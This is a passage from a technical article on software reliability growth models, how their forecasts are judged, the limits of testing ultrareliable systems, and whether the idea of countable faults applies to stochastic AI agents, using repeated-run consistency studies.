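Over the next ten hours, the expected number of failures is 1.485 × (1 − exp(−0.267)) ≈ 0.348, so the probability of no failure is exp(−0.348), or about 71%.

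The estimates change sharply if the same 20 failures arrive later on average:

| Mean failure time (hours) | *b* | *a* | Faults left | Chance of ten failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0267 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 71% |
| 40 | 0.0123 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 38% |
| 45 | 0.0060 | 44.1 | 24.1 | 24% |
| 50 or more | none | none | none | none |

The estimate of remaining faults at 45 hours is almost three times the estimate at 40 hours, though the number of failures and the length of the test are the same in both cases.

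### Why the estimate can be infinite

If failures arrived at a constant rate for 100 hours, their expected average time would be 50 hours. Under the Goel–Okumoto model, failure intensity falls over time, so more failures are expected in the first half of the test than in the second, and the expected average is always below 50 hours. It approaches 50 only as *b* approaches zero, and *a* must then grow without bound for the curve to still pass through 20 failures at 100 hours. In the limit, there are infinitely many faults, each with an infinitely small rate, and m(t) is a straight line with a slope of 0.2 failures per hour.

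When the observed mean is 50 hours or more, the likelihood keeps rising as *b* falls towards zero, so no finite pair of values maximizes it. The failure times then contain no sign that repairs have reduced the failure intensity, though this does not show that the program has endless faults. The team can still use the constant rate of 0.2 per hour, which gives a 14% chance of ten failure-free hours, but it cannot estimate how many faults are left.

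Lyu's illustrative data list 24 failure times over about 71 hours. After 40 hours, the 19 failures so far have an average failure time of 20.1 hours. This is just over half of the elapsed time, so no finite estimate exists yet. After 56 hours and 22 failures, the method gives an estimate of about 15 remaining faults, and after 72 hours and 24 failures, it gives about seven.

Chance alone can produce the same result even when repairs are working. If a program's true values are *a* = 44 and *b* = 0.006, as in the 45-hour row of the table, the mean failure time in 100-hour tests with 20 failures has a standard deviation of about 6.4 hours. It would be 50 hours or more in about one such test in five.

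Lyu describes the opposite problem, where the estimated total sometimes comes out almost equal to the number of failures already seen. This happens in the worked example if the team uses the Jelinski–Moranda model, which requires a whole number of faults. The most likely value of *N* is 20, and 21 is almost as likely. If *N* = 20, no faults remain and the program will never fail again. Statisticians have long criticised both tendencies. Lyu reports that Meinhold and Singpurwalla replied in 1983 that infinite estimates cast doubt on the method of inference rather than on the model.

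### How uncertain the estimate is

A point estimate such as 1.5 remaining faults has wide uncertainty. In the worked example, a likelihood-based 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 12 remaining faults. Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* shows similarly wide uncertainty in the output of his own estimation program after 136 failures on one project. The most likely mean time to the next failure was 20.4 hours, with 95% limits of about seven hours and 999,999 hours. The upper limit corresponded to a total of 136 faults, all already found.

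More testing improves the Goel–Okumoto estimates only up to a point. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that they do not converge on the true values even if the test goes on forever. The data are limited because a program with about 21 faults will produce only about 21 failures, however long the team tests. Since the actual number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, a team that found every fault would still know *a* only to within a standard error of about √21, or 4.6.

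That result concerns *a*, the average number of faults across all the programs the same process might have produced. The team cares more about the faults left in its own program. Continued testing resolves that uncertainty by finding them, but the uncertainty is greatest in the middle of a test, when managers want to know whether to stop.

### Using the estimate to decide when to stop

Halving the failure intensity takes 0.69/*b* hours of further testing, which is 26 hours in the worked example. Goel and Okumoto used the same reasoning to find the cheapest time to release a program. Nagaraju and Fiondella give the formula, in which c₁ is the cost of fixing a fault during testing, c₂ the cost of fixing it after release, and c₃ the cost of an hour's testing:

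t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Testing should stop when the expected saving from another hour of testing falls to the cost of that hour. If a fix costs $100 during testing and $5,000 after release, and testing costs $20 an hour, the team in the example should stop after about 185 hours.

The team doesn't know *a* and *b* in advance, so it has to refit the model as failures arrive. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on a data set of 397 faults. Releasing the first time the formula recommended it would have cost 21% more than the best choice in hindsight. Waiting until the recommendation persisted would have avoided almost all of that extra cost.

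### Faults of unequal size

Goel and Okumoto gave every fault the same failure rate, although in Adams's data on IBM software some faults caused failures thousands of times as often as others. Lyu defends this simplification. If a program has a finite number of faults with rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected number of failures by time *t* is the sum of 1 − exp(−λₖt) over all faults. When the rates do not vary much, this sum is close to a Goel–Okumoto curve that uses the average rate. Lyu calls the exponential curve a first-order approximation to every model with finitely many faults, and thinks this partly explains its success.

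The Goel–Okumoto model can greatly underestimate the number of remaining faults when some faults cause failures much more often than others. Suppose a program has 18 faults that each cause a failure every 25 hours on average and 20 that each cause one every 2,000 hours. In 100 hours of testing, the team would expect to find almost all 18 frequent faults and about one of the rare ones. About 19 faults would remain, but a Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the expected failure times would give an estimate of 0.5.

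The estimate of current failure intensity is much better, at 0.018 per hour against a true value of 0.023. The rare faults add so little to the intensity that missing them hardly matters in the short run. But if the team keeps testing until hour 200, the forecast made at hour 100 will be about 20 times too low, because the model treats every remaining fault as one testers will soon find.

Yamada and Osaki proposed a model with two classes of fault, one easy to find and one hard. Huang, Lyu and Kuo include it in their survey in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models*. The model could represent this program exactly, but the team would have to estimate the number of hard-to-find faults and their detection rate from the only one it had found.

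### Alternatives and what they assume

Musa's execution-time model of 1975 uses the same exponential curve as Goel and Okumoto, but measures exposure in processor time. According to Lyu, the switch from calendar time simplified the models and improved their predictions. Musa also added two conversion factors:

- The fault reduction factor is the net number of faults removed per failure. If 100 failures lead to repairs that remove 97 faults and introduce two, the factor is 0.95.
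- The test compression factor converts test time into operating time. If an hour of testing exercises the program as much as ten hours of normal use, the 71% chance in the worked example applies to 100 hours of use.

Musa admitted that the only practical way to find the compression factor was to take it from a similar project with a similar test environment. He thought that without this factor, the model could accurately show a team's progress but not the absolute failure rate in the field.

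The model that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984 drops the finite total. Each failure and repair lowers the failure intensity by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, so early repairs help more than later ones. This suits a program with a few frequent faults and many rare ones. If λ₀ is the initial intensity and θ sets the size of the proportional drop, then

λ = λ₀ exp(−θm)

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

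In a logarithmic model, the expected number of failures grows ever more slowly but without limit. The model can forecast failure intensity but cannot estimate how many faults remain.

Littlewood and Verrall (1973) questioned whether a repair always helps. In their model, as in Jelinski and Moranda's, the time to the next failure is exponentially distributed, but its rate is random. The rate before the *i*th failure follows a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter, ψ(i), which rises as repairs accumulate. The average rate, α/ψ(i), therefore falls and reliability tends to improve, but any particular repair may make the program worse.

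Suppose α is 3 and a repair raises ψ from 10 to 11. The average failure rate falls from 0.30 to 0.27 per hour, but there is a 46% chance that the repaired program fails more often than before. The estimated failure rate also falls while the program runs without failing. After ten hours without a failure, a program with α = 3 and ψ = 10 has an expected failure rate of 0.15 per hour, half its initial value. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, by contrast, the failure intensity changes only when a failure leads to a repair.

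Musa called this model perhaps the most mathematically elegant of all, but hard to understand and computationally demanding. Lyu adds that users must choose suitable probability distributions in advance, and that most software engineers lack the statistical training to do so.

The S-shaped models address a different objection. The Goel–Okumoto failure intensity is highest in the first minute of testing, but in many projects the number of failures rises slowly before it accelerates and then levels off. Huang and colleagues describe two explanations:

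- In the delayed S-shaped model, testers learn as they go, so the rate at which they find each fault rises from zero towards *b*. The curve is m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)exp(−bt)), and the failure intensity peaks at time 1/*b*.
- In the inflected S-shaped model, some faults hide others, so testers can reach them only after programmers have removed the ones in front. If *r* is the proportion of faults that testers can reach at the start, the curve is m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))/(1 + ψ·exp(−bt)), where ψ here stands for (1 − r)/r. When *r* is 1, this is the Goel–Okumoto model.

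An S-shaped model can give a finite estimate of remaining faults when Goel–Okumoto cannot. For example, given 20 failures in 100 hours with a mean failure time of 50 hours, the delayed S-shaped model estimates 6.7. That estimate depends entirely on the assumption that testers started slowly, and has no basis if they did not.

Other models allow for imperfect repairs. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) gives a version by Goel and Okumoto in which the failure intensity after *i* − 1 repairs is φ[N − p(i − 1)]. The formula makes sense only if *p* is the probability that a repair works, because *p* = 1 then gives the Jelinski–Moranda model, but the paper describes *p* as the probability of imperfect debugging. If a program starts with 22 faults and nine repairs in ten succeed, an average of four faults remain after 20 repairs, compared with two if every repair succeeds.

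Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2004), in *Analysis of Software Fault Removal Policies*, call it impractical to assume that programmers repair faults instantly and perfectly. They cite evidence that most faults customers encounter come from repairs to other faults. Their model tracks the number of faults removed and the number awaiting repair, and they solve its equations numerically. If repairs in the worked example took ten hours on average, about 0.5 known faults would still be awaiting repair at hour 100, in addition to the 1.5 undiscovered faults.

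The choice of model matters a great deal in the worked example. The table compares four of them on the same data, 20 failures in 100 hours with a mean failure time of 30 hours. The Musa–Okumoto row uses the curve that matches those figures, because a full maximum-likelihood fit would need the individual failure times.

| Model | Faults left | Failures expected in the next 100 hours | Chance of ten failure-free hours |
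|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Delayed S-shaped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Goel–Okumoto | 1.5 | 1.4 | 71% |
| Musa–Okumoto | no finite number | 4.9 | 51% |

The individual failure times would help the team choose a model, but only a little. In the first ten hours, the delayed S-shaped curve predicts 2.8 failures, Goel–Okumoto 5.0 and Musa–Okumoto 6.4. Such counts vary randomly by about two failures either way, so 20 failures are hardly enough to distinguish models with similar predictions. Lyu reports that some researchers therefore recommend running several models on the same data and trusting whichever has predicted best so far.

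### The assumptions of the Goel–Okumoto model

*Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) lists four assumptions for the Goel–Okumoto model, and Lyu lists six for the closely related Jelinski–Moranda model. The list below combines these two lists and adds three assumptions (numbers 7 to 9) that authors usually leave unstated.

1. Failures come from faults that are in the software when testing starts, and the expected number of these faults, *a*, is finite.
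2. Every remaining fault causes failures at the same rate, *b*, and this rate does not change during the test.
3. Faults cause failures independently of one another, so the number of failures in one period carries no information about the number in the next, once *a* and *b* are known.
4. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes its first failure. If they take longer, the testers ignore repeat failures from the same fault.
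5. Each repair removes the fault completely and introduces no new ones.
6. Testers use the software as its users will, so the operational profile is the same in testing and in the field and stays the same throughout.
7. The oracle recognises every failure and does not reject correct results.
8. Testers measure exposure in a unit that reflects the opportunities for failure, such as processor time or the number of demands, instead of calendar time.
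9. Apart from the repairs, the software stays the same. Nobody adds features, replaces components or changes the settings while the failures are being counted.

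## How accurate reliability growth models have been and where they stop working

Few projects satisfy all nine assumptions, so in practice a model should be judged by whether its forecasts come true. A close fit to past failures is weak evidence that they will, because a curve with two or three adjustable parameters can fit most smooth data. A fair test is to fit the model to the failures up to some point and compare its forecast with the later failures.

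### Judging a sequence of forecasts

A single forecast is hard to judge, because a program given a 71% chance of ten failure-free hours may fail in the sixth even if the forecast was sound. Littlewood and colleagues therefore judged sequences of forecasts. After each failure, the model forecasts the probability distribution of the time to the next one, using only the failures so far. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Littlewood, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, summarises the two main tools for judging them, which date from the 1980s.

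The first is the u-plot. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the next failure comes within *t* hours. When the failure arrives, the assessor puts the actual wait into F to get a number *u* between 0 and 1. A *u* of 0.2 means the model gave an 80% chance of a longer wait. If the forecasts are accurate, the values of *u* spread evenly, with about a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the proportion of values at or below each point from 0 to 1, so accurate forecasts give a line near the diagonal. A line above the diagonal means that short waits were more common than forecast, so the model was too optimistic. The largest vertical gap between the line and the diagonal measures the error.

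In this example, two models each forecast five waits, using exponential distributions. Model A's average waits are always twice model B's.

| Actual wait (hours) | A's average forecast | *u* for A | B's average forecast | *u* for B | B's density ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.44 | 6 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.12 | 7.5 | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 18 | 0.57 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
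| 11 | 20 | 0.42 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.15 |

All of A's values are below 0.6, and its largest gap from the diagonal is 0.43, compared with 0.27 for B. A looks optimistic, but five forecasts are too few to be sure, since an accurate model would show a gap that large about one time in five. The u-plot can also miss errors. If a model is optimistic early in a project and pessimistic later, the errors can cancel and leave a line near the diagonal.

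The second tool, the prequential (predictive sequential) likelihood ratio, compares two models. For each wait, the assessor divides the probability density that model B assigned to the actual outcome by the density that model A assigned to it, then multiplies the ratios together. The ratios in the last column of the table multiply to 2.9, so B assigned the observed waits almost three times the probability density that A did. If the ratio keeps growing as failures accumulate, B is the better forecaster. This tool penalises erratic forecasts as well as biased ones, but it only ranks the models, so the better one may still forecast poorly.

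Littlewood and colleagues also found a way to correct a model with its own u-plot, which they called recalibration. Suppose half of past failures came by the time the model had given them a 30% chance of occurring. Recalibration then changes the model's next 30% forecast to 50%. The new forecast is G(F(t)), where F(t) is the model's forecast and G is the u-plot of its earlier forecasts. Because G uses only past errors, the result is still a genuine forecast, and the same two tools can be used to judge it. Recalibration works when a model keeps making the same kind of error. Researchers have since used it on forecasts for Waymo's self-driving cars.

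### Results on real projects

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, tested eight models on 50 sets of failure data, of which 22 came from system testing, ten from field use and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted each model to the first two-thirds of each data set and forecast the rest. The table shows the number of data sets on which a model fitted well (an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and forecast the final number of failures to within 10%.

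| Model | System test (22) | Field (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Generalized Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The best model overall met this standard on 21 of the 50 data sets, or 42%. Musa–Okumoto was the best on industrial data and one of the two worst on open-source data, where it forecast too many failures. A good fit did not guarantee a good forecast. Ullah and colleagues could fit the Goel–Okumoto model to 21 of the 22 system-test data sets, but it met the combined standard on only six. On system-test data, the weaker models tended to forecast too few failures, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to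 release.

The 10% standard is also looser than it looks because it applies to total failures, including those the team has already seen. If a team has seen 67 failures and the true total is 100, a forecast of 110 meets the standard. But it implies 43 new failures when only 33 occur, a 30% error in the number the team wanted to know.

NASA's Space Shuttle is a more favourable case. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, applied his own growth model to four releases of the Shuttle's flight software, each with between 7 and 14 recorded failures. The model has the same exponential form as Goel and Okumoto's, but it can leave out early failures, which Schneidewind considered less informative about the current product. He tried every possible starting point and kept the one that gave the smallest squared error. He measured time in 30-day intervals of continuous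 execution.

| Release | Forecast made at interval | Failures forecast to remain | Failures that followed | Forecast wait for the next | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 0.95 | 1 | no forecast | 43.7 |
| C | 20 | 1.87 | 2 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| D | 18 | 7.36 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

For release B, the model forecast about one more failure, and one occurred after a further 3.6 years of continuous running. Release A had no later failures on record to compare with its forecast of 4.76.

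Schneidewind compared 18 forecasts of various kinds with the actual results and found an average error of 23%, with a standard deviation of 28%. Eleven of the forecasts were within 8% of the actual value, and the other seven were off by 24% to 84%. The forecasts come from only four releases, and some restate others in different units, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate trials would be.

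The Shuttle team used the forecasts as one input to a release decision. Schneidewind's rule required the model to forecast less than one remaining failure and a time to next failure longer than the mission, about eight days. At interval 18, Release A easily passed the second test but failed the first. The model forecast that reducing the expected number of remaining failures to 0.6 would take another 34 intervals, or 2.8 years of continuous execution. Few commercial projects could wait that long or match the Shuttle's testing, in which several facilities ran the software for years through a variety of operational and training scenarios.

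### Why no model is best everywhere

Each growth model is based on assumptions about how faults differ in size and how quickly people find them, and both vary between projects. Ullah and colleagues suggest that S-shaped curves suit open-source software because its users and reviewers are slow to respond to a new release. A professional test team starts work on the first day, so a model in which the failure rate falls from the beginning may suit its projects better.

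A 1986 study by Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, cited by Ullah and colleagues, compared ten models using five evaluation methods and found that the best model depended on the method used.

Littlewood accepts that no single model is accurate in all circumstances, and that nobody can tell in advance which will suit a particular project. A team can run several models side by side and use u-plots and likelihood ratios to judge which forecasts to trust, if any. This takes little work, but the team needs enough failures to test the forecasts against. A team that has seen 20 failures and uses the first ten to fit its models has only ten forecasts per model to check.

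Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering on the blog Shape of Code, is more sceptical. In *Good enough reliability models* (2024), he argues that there is too little data to show that any model consistently predicts better than the others, and that nearly all of it comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. After reading the research more closely, he concluded in *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) that no model yet does better than a worst-case calculation. He adds that much of the data comes from testers who were probably trying to find as many faults as possible, so it is unclear how the data relates to customers' experience.

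*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a worst-case bound of this kind. If a program starts with *N* faults, its average failure rate after *t* hours of use is at most N/(et). This is the continuous-time form of the limit that Bishop later rescaled for new profiles. For the team in the earlier worked example, with 21.5 faults and 100 hours of testing, the bound is 0.079 failures per hour, about twice the Goel–Okumoto estimate of 0.04. The bound holds however fault sizes are distributed, but calculating it requires an estimate of *N*.

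When Jones complained on the mailing list that he could find no papers comparing the forecast time to the next fault with the actual time, Littlewood replied that he had published methods for making that comparison about 40 years earlier. Littlewood agreed that published data remain scarce, and said that the many newer models had brought only very minor gains in accuracy. His methods can show a team whether a model is working on its own project once failures have accumulated, but Jones wants a model that a team could trust on a new project before then, and nobody has produced one.

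### The limit for very reliable systems

All these checks need failures to compare with the forecasts, and a very reliable program produces almost none. Butler and Finelli divide systems into three bands: low reliability (more than one failure per 1,000 hours), moderate reliability (between one per 1,000 and one per 10 million hours), and ultrareliability (anything better). Software that controls an aircraft in flight falls in the last band. A typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours.

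The direct way to check such a figure is to run the system and wait for a failure. That would take over a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

A growth model might seem to offer a shortcut, because it uses the trend across many versions instead of waiting on the last one. Butler and Finelli tested this idea with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured the failure probability of six programs at successive stages of repair. In all six programs, the logarithm of the failure probability fell roughly in a straight line as programmers removed faults. For one of them, program A1, the fitted line is

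ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415i

where *p* is the probability of failure per input and *i* is the number of the fault. Each repair therefore cuts the failure probability by about 76%. The table compares the line with the measurements, with both converted to failures per 10,000 inputs.

| Faults removed | Measured | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,803 | 3,075 |
| 2 | 1,068 | 747 |
| 3 | 26 | 181 |
| 4 | 21 | 44 |
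| 5 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure during the flight below one in a billion, the probability of failure per input must be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The line first drops below that figure at the 24th fault, so programmers must find and remove the first 23. According to the line, the 23rd causes a failure on one input in about 10¹⁴. At a tenth of a second per input, it would take 340,000 years on average to cause a failure. For the other five programs, the number of faults to remove ranged from nine to 58. The average time for the last of these to cause a failure ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

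The straight line is a rough fit, and Butler and Finelli extend it far beyond the data. The last measured probability for A1 is about three times the line's value. A line through only the last four points would fall by 35% per repair, so testers would have to remove about 68 faults, and the last would take over a million years to appear. The conclusion still holds because it hardly depends on the curve. Under any model, the last fault removed before reaching the target must cause failures almost as rarely as the target allows, and testers can't find it faster than it causes failures.

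Faster testing helps enough only if a system acts very rarely. If a system receives one input a minute and testers can run inputs 1,000 times faster, the wait for the last fault in A1 is still 42 years. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target needs only about 1.3 years of testing, provided the oracle is just as quick.

Redundancy is another proposed way to reduce the testing needed. If three teams separately write versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion runs. But in practice the failures aren't independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs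 and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Proving that simultaneous failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in 1993 without using a growth model at all. Their argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from the assessor's prior beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the evidence. Suppose that an assessor begins with no preference among possible failure rates and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is

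t₀/(t₀ + t)

When *t* equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of getting through the next year. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be only one in a billion, a system must first run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An assessor with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but then almost all the confidence comes from those beliefs. A year of failure-free running provides fewer than 9,000 of the billion hours that the claim requires. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, requires the assessor to state only part of their prior beliefs.

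### How many clean demands support a claim

Growth models also have a weakness at every level of reliability. They either assume that the latest repair worked or average out the occasional bad one. But a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and failures from before the repair give no information about its effect. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends conservatively treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free use since the last repair.

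The calculation is simple. If a program fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes *n* demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many clean demands rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. At 95% confidence, 300 demands without a failure support a claim that the program fails on fewer than 1% of demands, and 3,000 support a claim of fewer than 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a program failing at the stated rate or worse would pass such a test at most one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 4.6/*p* demands instead of 3/*p*.

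If one demand fails, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 3,000 demands supports an upper bound on the failure probability of only 0.16%. If programmers repair the fault, the count of demands starts again from zero.

A program must be far more reliable than its target to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in 2,000 demands meets a target of one failure in 1,000, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail less than about once in 28,000 demands.

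The rule also holds only if the demands are independent. If the 3,000 demands are 300 groups of ten near-identical requests, and each group passes or fails as a whole, they support a claim of 1%, not 0.1%.

The demands must also come from the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a way to adjust the bound when they do not. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 clean tests were refund requests, but refunds make up 20% of real use. Thirty clean tests rule out only refund failure rates above about 10%, so refund failures alone could affect about 2% of real use. The bound for the whole program therefore rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

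### Which targets are within reach

The same rule works for hours of operation. To support a claim that the failure intensity is below λ, the software must run for 3/λ hours without failing. The table shows what different targets require at 95% confidence, assuming each demand takes a minute.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 5 hours |
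| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 10 copies for 4 months |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 copies for a year |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 copies for a year |

The first four rows are realistic for a well-funded project. Nuclear protection systems need a failure probability of around one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands, which Littlewood describes as fairly modest and possible to test. Demonstrating these probabilities with 99% confidence takes 4,600 and 46,000 failure-free demands, respectively. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B underwent the larger test.

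That test came after the regulator had licensed the system. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the evidence available at licensing included no test statistically representative of real demands. Experts agreed that this evidence supported only one in 1,000. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that this lower reliability was enough.

Growth models also have their best record in this modest range, although progress slows as reliability improves. Littlewood gives figures for a command-and-control system during debugging. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of execution, a growth model estimated an average wait of 289 seconds for the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly 12 times as much testing had increased the estimated wait less than fourfold.

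A system's design can sometimes support a stronger reliability claim than testing alone. Sizewell B backs up its primary protection system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired one. Littlewood suggests that engineers might be able to argue that such a simple system is perfect, with only a one-in-100 chance that they are wrong. If that chance is independent of whether the primary system fails, and the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, both systems fail together at most once in a million demands. No feasible test could demonstrate that rate directly, and the one-in-100 figure depends on expert judgement.

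## Whether a stochastic agent has faults that can be counted

The Goel–Okumoto model and its relatives assume that a program has a finite number of faults, which particular inputs activate and programmers remove one at a time. Counting the demands a program handles without failure requires no such assumption. An AI agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so it is unclear what a count of its faults would refer to. The simplest case is a frozen version, meaning a configuration of model, prompts, tools and settings that stays unchanged during the assessment.

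### Two agents that score 90%

Two agents could each complete 90% of the tasks their users set. One, the selective agent, always fails on the same tenth of those tasks and always succeeds on the rest. The other, the erratic agent, has a 10% chance of failing on any task, however easy.

If a tester picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the selective agent succeeds every time with probability 0.90, and the erratic agent with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. If the tester instead picks eight different tasks at random and runs each once, the probability is 0.43 for both agents, so a user who never repeats a task cannot tell them apart.

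Users of the selective agent can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, but running a failed task again doesn't help. The erratic agent's failures have no pattern to learn, but if they are easy to spot, retrying each failed task once cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%.

It matters even more to anyone trying to repair the agent. Suppose the selective agent fails on 20 kinds of task, each making up 0.5% of use, and its developers fix each kind when it first causes a failure. The agent then matches the program that Jelinski and Moranda described. The developers can expect about eight failures in the first 100 tasks, leaving a failure rate of 6.1%, and about 18 in the first 500, leaving a rate of 0.8%.

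Suppose the erratic agent's developers add an instruction after each failure to prevent that particular mistake, but the agent still fails 10% of its tasks. On average, it will fail ten of the first 100 tasks and 50 of the first 500. Because the failure rate is constant, the Goel–Okumoto model gives no finite estimate of remaining faults in about half of such tests. In the other half, it gives a finite estimate that doesn't correspond to anything in the agent.

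### What repeated runs show about real agents

Real agents fall between these extremes. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) ran three sizes of GPT-5.6, which it calls Luna, Terra and Sol, on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs with automatic checks. Each model attempted each task twice under identical conditions. Depending on the model, 16 to 19 tasks passed on exactly one attempt.

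| Model | Average pass rate | Passed both attempts | Expected if purely selective | Expected if purely erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 59.8% | 50.6% | 59.8% | 35.8% |
| Terra | 64.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% | 41.5% |
| Sol | 75.3% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

The correlation between two attempts at the same task would be 1 for a purely selective agent and 0 for a purely erratic one. From these figures, the correlation is about 0.62 for Luna, 0.60 for Terra and 0.41 for Sol. The estimates are rough because there are only 87 tasks, but none is close to 0 or 1.

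Longer series of attempts give similar results. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. An agent that always passed or always failed any given task would have scored 61% on the second measure, and one with the same 61% chance of success on every attempt would have scored about 2%.

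METR, a research organisation, publishes the outcomes of repeated runs of many AI systems on software tasks. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. That places METR's agents nearer the selective end, although tasks that are far too easy or too hard for an agent produce unanimous results whatever the agent is like.

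The broadest study of consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. A task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed. It is 1 when all five runs have the same outcome and lowest when they split three to two.

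Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order of those actions.

The measure does not reflect quality, because an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. It also depends on the number of runs. Our erratic agent would score 0.64 over a very long series but about 0.71 on average over five runs.

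Rabanser and colleagues also measured robustness (whether performance holds up under tool errors and reworded instructions), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). Agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more.

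That score is useful for comparing agents, but it is not a probability of failure in use. It weights the three dimensions equally, and the two benchmarks do not represent any particular user's tasks.

### What might count as a fault

One way to keep the idea of a fault is to widen the definition of an input. For programs whose failures disappear on a second try, Littlewood and Strigini counted the state of the machine as part of the input. For an agent, the input would include the random numbers that select each word. It would also include small variations in how the servers do the arithmetic, since Rabanser and colleagues saw results vary even when they switched off random sampling on the models that allow it.

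By this definition, the erratic agent has a failure region made up of every combination of task and random draw that ends in failure. The region covers a tenth of the possible draws for every task. But no repair removes it without affecting other combinations. Changing the prompt alters the outcome of nearly every combination, so some failures disappear and new ones appear.

An agent's success at a task can also depend on how the task is worded. Xingyu Zhao, who argues that traditional reliability concepts carry over to language models, cites a study in which changing only the format of a prompt shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. An agent's failures on one kind of task may therefore be scattered among the task's possible wordings, with no boundary that a programmer could find and fix.

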